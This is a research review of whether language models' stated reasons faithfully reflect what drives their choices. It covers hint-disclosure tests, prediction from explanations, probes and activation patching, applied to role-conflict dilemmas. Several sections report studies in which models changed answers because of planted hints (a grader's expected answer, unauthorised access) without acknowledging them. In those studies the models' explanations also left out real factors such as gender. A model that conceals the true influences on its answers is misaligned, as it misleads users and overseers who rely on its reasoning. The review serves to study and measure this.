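A related test adds a cue that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

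A 2025 Anthropic study applied the test to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a lower figure from the same study, under 20%, which may refer to particular hints rather than the average.

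Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 70% of these cases overall, and in 40% to 90% for individual models. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Switches that the model attributed to it |
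|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two social hints have the lowest disclosure rates. This suggests that models may also fail to disclose the cues they should in role conflicts, such as who is asking, because those cues are social too.

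The rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same answers gave 83% overall instead of 70%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier rate, and Young says one likely reason is that the hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have been ordinary variation. With the earlier-conversation hint, answers switched in 650 of 5,976 runs. If 2% of answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, then in about 120 of those switches the model had no influence to acknowledge. A second run without hints would measure this variation.

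### Predicting the next choice

A good explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions about health, business and ethics. A second model saw the first model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, once with the first model's explanation and once without.

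The score is the share of errors that the explanation removed. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, or 30%. The measured scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. The explanations therefore seem to contain information about the particular model, not just sensible arguments that any model could offer.

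Some explanations were still very misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the principle it had cited implied letting the car continue again.

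The same test would suit RoleConflictBench. A second model would read the father–judge story, GPT-4.1's choice and its reason, then predict what GPT-4.1 would choose if the urgency levels were swapped. If the reasons sounded sensible but didn't improve these predictions, they would be of little use for understanding how GPT-4.1 handles urgency.

The experimenter should also collect reasons without giving the model a list of values. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input to change it. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt brought their edits closer to the evidence people pointed to, but made the edits less faithful. The study suggests that such rationales may reflect the structure of the prompt. A list of ten values could have a similar effect on GPT-4.1's reasons.

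### Before or after the answer

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two things that calling an explanation "faithful" can mean. It may mean that the explanation describes the decision correctly, which is possible whether the model writes it before or after answering. It may also mean that the written reasoning helped cause the answer, which is possible only if the model wrote it before answering.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is not always accurate. In an example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender. In their main experiments, the researchers also asked for reasoning before the answer, and they found similar omissions.

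Written reasoning may also have little connection with the final answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. In these cases, the reasoning steps were almost as similar as in cases where the answers agreed, and only the final attribution changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

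*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly better than other models at disclosing the cues that influence them. But the two groups differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the reasons before choosing.

Young's comparison within the same replies comes closer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many may have just kept the final text short. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

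On balance, reasoning written before the answer seems more likely to reveal an influence, at least in models trained to reason at length. The evidence doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot gives a more faithful reason when asked to put it first. For role conflicts, the experimenter could run every matched pair both answer first and reason first, then compare the four cells of the table. The experimenter would need to count flipped choices separately for each order, because reasoning first might change the decisions as well as the explanations.

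Another test can show whether the reasoning affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether the continuation changes. In a role conflict, the experimenter could change "the bail order cannot wait" to "the bail order can wait until Monday" and let the model finish. If it still chose the judge, that sentence probably wasn't needed for the choice. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the answer a model would give at each stage of its reasoning. If GPT-4.1 already favoured the judge before writing anything about the bail order, and its answer never changed, the reasoning that followed would look more like justification than deliberation.

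### What these tests can get wrong

All of these comparisons depend on edits that change only one factor, which are hard to make. Changing a child's high fever to a runny nose lowers the stakes as well as the urgency, so if the choice flips, an explanation that cited the danger to the child may be as faithful as one that cited the time pressure. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. The minimal pairs used to test for confounds help too, but some facts can't be changed alone without making the story absurd.

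Changing one fact at a time can also miss a real reason. Suppose a model puts the parent first because the child is ill and because nobody else is at home, and either fact would have been enough. Removing just one of them would then leave the choice unchanged, even though both were reasons for it.

| Child ill? | Someone else at home? | Parent chosen, out of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 10 |
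| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| No | Yes | 2 |

Changing either fact alone has no effect, so the test would count both as irrelevant and lower the model's score for citing them. Only changing both shows that they matter. Mayne and colleagues criticise single-concept edits for missing such combinations, and allow their related questions to differ in two features. Model G's unchanged choice doesn't prove that urgency had no influence either, because it could be a ceiling effect.

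A reason that leaves out a factor isn't always faulty, because a short reason can't list everything that would have changed the decision. If Model H had written "your son needs you", most readers would understand that he needed help now, even though a keyword search for "urgent" would find nothing. Judges should therefore decide whether a reason implies the factor, and the experimenter should check how well the judges agree with each other.

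An omission also matters more when the user doesn't already know what was left out. If the model doesn't mention the rain, the user can still judge the advice, because the rain is in their own story. But the woman with the broken machine couldn't tell from the answer she got that GPT-4.1 would have told a man to go home to his spouse.

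## What can measurements inside the model add?

A model's stated reason for a choice is also output, so it can leave the cause of the choice uncertain. Suppose a model puts the father's role first although the judge's demand is more urgent. The model may have failed to register the urgency, or it may have registered it and given it little weight. Stating the deadline more clearly might correct the first problem but would probably do little about the second.

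Shin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 has the second problem, meaning that it processes urgency but its role preferences then outweigh it. They see confirmation in the win rates, which were higher for roles with more urgent demands. This pattern shows that urgency, or something that varies with it, affected some choices, but not that urgency had any influence on the choices in which the less urgent demand won.

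Suppose two models, K and L, each have a preferred role in every pair. Model K detects urgency in only 40% of stories. In those, it chooses the role with the more urgent demand, and in the rest it chooses its preferred role. Model L detects urgency in every story, but urgency outweighs its preference in only 40% of them. In both models, the preferred role always wins when its demand is more urgent and wins 60% of the time when its demand is less urgent. Shin and colleagues' explanation describes Model L, but the same win rates could come from Model K.

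Asking the model directly which demand is more urgent would help, but a model might compare the two demands only when asked. Researchers can test this by looking inside the six Qwen3 and OLMo2 models in RoleConflictBench, because anyone who runs those models can read their internal numbers. They can't do this for GPT-4.1.

### Answer probabilities

The easiest internal numbers to use are the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose a model gives the father a 98% chance of winning when both demands are routine, and 88% when the judge's demand becomes critical. At temperature 0 it answers "father" both times, so the win rate doesn't change, even though the odds of choosing the judge have risen by a factor of about 7. In this example, the context affected the model's probabilities, but not enough to outweigh its preference for the father.

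Probabilities can therefore distinguish Model K from Model L. Changing the urgency would move Model L's probabilities in every story but Model K's in only 40% of them. The experimenter also needs a baseline, such as the effect of changing the colour of a folder on the judge's desk, because almost any edit moves the probabilities slightly.

A probability that doesn't change is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the urgency without it affecting the choice. Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem. Their reasoning often determines the choice before they write the answer letter, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 regardless of what happened earlier.

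Researchers first developed measures of this kind for questions of fact, where a text can contradict what a model learned in training. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores. The *persuasion score* measures how much a particular context c changes the distribution of answers A to a question q:

persuasion(c) = KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) )

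KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Matton and colleagues also used to measure shifts in answers. The second distribution is the average over all contexts. The *susceptibility score* of a question is its average persuasion score, weighted by the probability of each context. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

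For role conflicts, a low susceptibility score could come from a strong role preference or a weak response to urgency. Suppose a question has two equally likely contexts, one that adds 1 to the log odds of choosing the father and one that subtracts 1.

| Father's lead in log odds | Father chosen in the two contexts | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% and 27% | 0.111 |
| 4 | 99.3% and 95.3% | 0.009 |

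This is another ceiling effect. The context moves the log odds by the same amount in both rows, but the score in the second row is one-twelfth of the score in the first.

Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 122 topics such as countries' capitals and official languages. Half of the people, places and other entities in the questions were real, and GPT-4 invented the rest. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible for real entities than for invented ones on 73 topics when the questions were open and on 61 when they were yes–no. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when the entity and its answer had appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Perhaps models are also harder to sway about roles that appear often in their training data, but this experiment included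 no conflicts between roles.

The persuasion score doesn't record the direction of a change. If the father's probability starts at 50%, a context that raises it to 80% gets the same score as one that lowers it to 20%. This may partly explain why the score was a poor guide to whether a context had changed the model's answer. In 59% of topics with open questions, contexts that led the 6.9-billion-parameter model to adopt their answer had significantly higher scores than those that left its answer unchanged. With yes–no questions, which are closer to a choice between A and B, this was true of only 34% of topics.

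A later measure, from *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025), accounts for direction by calculating how far a context shifts the model's original answers towards a target distribution that the experimenter chooses. In a role conflict, the target could be the more urgent role. A context that moved the model away from that role would then no longer count as persuasive.

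### Probes

Before a language model produces an answer, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a direction in the space of activations. An experimenter could train a probe on some stories to predict which of two demands is more urgent, then test it on other stories.

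A probe's accuracy can partly reflect information that is available without looking inside the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instruction and a user's opposing instruction, such as whether to answer in the JSON data format or in plain text. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the instructions reached 80%, so the activations added 17 percentage points.

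A probe for urgency needs the same kind of baseline, because it could be detecting only words such as "emergency". The experimenter could train a second classifier on another model's numerical summary of the text, then test both classifiers on stories that express urgency in words missing from the training set.

The probe on Llama also predicted the outcome of the conflict, but a model's internal states must differ in some way whenever it produces different outcomes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that probes trained on whether a model succeeds or fails may detect the answer it is about to give rather than the reasoning behind it. A probe trained to predict "father" or "judge" would have this problem. It must instead be trained to predict the urgency of the demands, using stories where the more urgent role sometimes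 loses.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers often test for use by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer's instruction in 13% of usable answers on a set of four conflicts. Adding the direction from the most accurate probe, the one that best separated the two outcomes, raised this only to 16%, while adding the average of four separate probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%.

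*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests why a probe that separates two groups well may steer a model poorly. The probe can rely on small but very regular differences between the groups, whereas steering works best along the line between their average activations. In that study, the probe directions were only loosely aligned with this line (a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46, where 1 means identical). A failed attempt to steer with an urgency probe would therefore not prove that the model ignores urgency.

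### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests more directly whether a model uses some information. The experimenter runs the model on two nearly identical prompts and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, those activations carried information that affects the choice.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, applied this to conflicts between stored knowledge and supplied text. Their prompts stated that the capital of France is London, asked for the capital of France, and told the model either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. The two versions differed only in that instruction. After training Llama-3.1-8B on the task, they copied the outputs of its attention components, which bring in information from earlier tokens, from one version of the prompt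 to the other. Copying these outputs in layers 12 to 16, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to switch the answer between Paris and London in either direction. The answers became available mainly around layer 24, so the model seems to have selected its source before it retrieved the answer.

They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that does the same job. If u is that direction, with length 1, and h is the list of activations at the last token, the edited activations are

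h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The first two terms remove the part of h along u, and the last adds a chosen amount c in its place. With c = 6 the model tended to answer from the context, and with c = −6 from stored knowledge, even though the prompt no longer said which to use. It got both answers right for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction and no edit. The same direction worked in the version of Llama without the special training (73%), so training on the task probably did not create it. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

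The "knob" that controls the balance between stored knowledge and context in the capitals task may not control the balance between a role preference and urgency. In the capitals task, the competing answer is usually written in the text, where the model can copy it, and the knob worked less well when the model had to reason from the context. In a role conflict, no sentence states the answer. The model has to compare two demands, and the role names are in the story too, so "rely on the context" doesn't clearly favour urgency over roles. It would be easy to check whether the knob works here by adjusting it while Llama reads RoleConflictBench stories. If the effect of urgency on the log odds rose while answers to stories with equal urgency stayed the same, the two kinds of conflict would have something in common.

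Later work makes a single setting for all tasks less plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the underlying knowledge constant and introduced conflicts into tasks that depend on it to different degrees. The harm to performance depended on both how much the task relied on knowledge and how plausible the conflicting text was. Asking for an explanation, or repeating material, made models rely more on the text. This helped when the text was all they needed and hurt when they needed what they had learned in training. A request for reasons might also change how much a model relies on the details of a story about a father and a judge, so the experimenter should use the same request in the behavioural and internal tests.

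### Tracing an arbitrary preference

The conflicts over capitals have right answers, at least once the prompt says which source to use. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied a choice with no right answer by asking for a number between 1 and 30. In one set of prompts, the small model Qwen3-4B assigned 17 about 79% of the total probability for valid numbers. No fact in the request explains this, so it resembles a role preference in a balanced story.

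Huang and Liu found one neuron in layer 29 whose activation affected the choice. On one prompt, the answer changed from 17 to 15 when they increased that activation just before the model answered. Both numbers begin with 1, and the edit had already ended when the model processed that digit, so the edit must have affected the second digit through the model's cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. By swapping parts of the cache between the edited and unedited runs, they found that layers 32 and 33 carried about 68% of this effect.

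Huang and Liu measured the log odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit. The final answer depended less on the size of the effect than on how close the choice had been.

| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen because it was close to a tie | 0.39 | −0.03 | 17 becomes 15 |
| New wording, slightly stronger edit | 10.93 | 10.57 | Stays 17 |

The change was about 0.4 in both cases. A count of flipped answers would have recorded a complete success and a complete failure.

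The effect also depended on which alternative 17 was compared with. On the first prompt, the same edit raised the odds of 17 against 23 and lowered them against 15, so it makes little sense to say that the neuron "favours 17". Similarly, an edit that raises the odds of the father against the judge might lower them against a friend.

The neuron can change the choice, but it seems to explain little of how choices normally vary. Huang and Liu compared ordinary requests with requests for a random number, and copied activations between them. On a scale where 0 means the answers moved no closer to those for the other request and 1 means they fully matched them, copying the neuron's activation scored −0.06, while copying the layer's entire output at that point scored 0.42. A researcher who found a neuron that turned "father" into "judge" would need to make the same comparison before claiming that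 the neuron was the source of the role preference.

This is a small study of a narrow question. Huang and Liu traced one model in detail, with 4 billion parameters, and picked the main prompt because the model's answer had flipped. They later tried twelve new wordings, but only one met their conditions for a test, and the model's answer to it stayed at 17. They don't claim to know where the preference for 17 comes from or to have found the full mechanism.

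### Values and preferred tasks

No published study seems to have examined a model's internal activations during conflicts between social roles, or how urgency affects such choices internally. The closest work concerns moral judgments and choices between tasks.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate machinery for morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had 14 open models complete a sentence judging each phrase. Using patching, they identified ten attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) in each model that influenced moral answers. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in 107 matched pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Without that comparison, they could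 easily have been labelled "moral heads". The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

Many of the internal features that had seemed to respond to moral content responded mostly to the word "morally". An "urgency feature" could likewise turn out to detect the word "urgent".

The study also gives an example of information that a model has but hardly uses. When the prompt asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models' top choice agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. Yet removing the internal direction linked to moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way. If urgency worked like this, a model could identify the more urgent demand, but removing that information would hardly change its choice.

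Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices that more closely resemble a role conflict. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, similar to a role's strength, and trained a probe on the model's activations to predict that score. The probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores, higher than for a probe trained on a separate model's summary of the text. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

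Tasks about cheese also scored higher on the probe when the prompt included an instruction to adore cheese. Across many such instructions, changes in the probe's scores closely matched changes in the model's choices. The direction therefore seems to reflect how much the model favours a task in the current context, not just the task's topic.

A similar probe could show how a model combines roles with urgency. The experimenter would measure the probe's score at the father's demand and at the judge's, then make the judge's demand more urgent. If the judge's score rose but stayed below the father's, that would be evidence that the role preference outweighed urgency. But choosing which task to do is different from advising someone else, so a probe direction found for one might not work for the other.

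### An experiment on urgency

The experiment needs an open model, and using one of the Qwen3 or OLMo2 models from RoleConflictBench would make the results comparable. It also needs minimal pairs, such as two versions of a story that are identical, including the father's demand, except that a judge's court papers are "due this morning" in one and "due next month" in the other. Both phrases should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

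In these models, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the story comes first, its activations are the same whether the next question is "Which demand is more urgent?" or "Which role should I prioritise?" If a model answers the first question correctly, the story's activations must therefore also have contained the necessary information when it answered the second. This doesn't show whether the model compared the two demands and used the result. Researchers can look for evidence of that in the activations at the last token before the answer, because the model computes the probabilities of A and B from them.

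The experimenter first records how much changing the deadline shifts the log odds of choosing the father. The experimenter then trains a probe at the last token to predict which demand is more urgent, and tests it on roles and time expressions that weren't used in training. The experimenter should report the probe's accuracy separately for stories where the model chose the more urgent role and stories where it didn't. If accuracy is high in the first group and close to the text baseline in the second, that would suggest a model like K. High accuracy in both groups would fit Model L.

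Patching then tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The experimenter copies the activations at the last token, one layer at a time, from the "this morning" run into the "next month" run. If the deadline moved the log odds by 2 and copying one layer moves them by 1.5, that layer's activations carry about three quarters of the effect. Copying all of the final layer's activations at that token always reproduces the whole effect, because the model computes its answer directly from them, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which copying reproduces the effect.

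To test whether these activations are specific to urgency, the experimenter can repeat the patching with the role label as a matched control, changing "judge" to "lawyer" while keeping the court papers and the deadline. Attention heads that carry 60% of the effect of the deadline but only 10% of the effect of the label are probably specific to urgency or something close to it. If they carry 60% of both, they are more likely part of a general mechanism for choosing between A and B, like the heads that Liga and colleagues found. Following their method, the experimenter should compare shares rather than raw effects, and should select the heads on one set of stories and test them on another. Changing the colour of the folder would again provide a baseline.

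The results would point to different explanations for choices that go against urgency.

| Is urgency readable at the last token? | Effect of the deadline on the log odds | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No, and the model can't say which demand is more urgent | None | It did not register the urgency |
| No, but the model can say which demand is more urgent | None | It had the information but did not bring it into the choice |
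| Yes | None | It compared the demands but gave urgency no weight |
| Yes | Clear, but smaller than the father's lead | The role preference outweighed urgency |

Only the last row matches Shin and colleagues' claim about GPT-4.1. One model could fit different rows for different pairs of roles, so the analyst should assign a row to each story rather than to the whole model.

A "no" in the first column is less certain than a "yes", because the model might encode urgency in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If patching at the last token changes the answer but the probe finds nothing, the probe has missed it. Outside researchers studying GPT-4.1 itself would still have to rely on its answers and any answer probabilities that OpenAI makes available.
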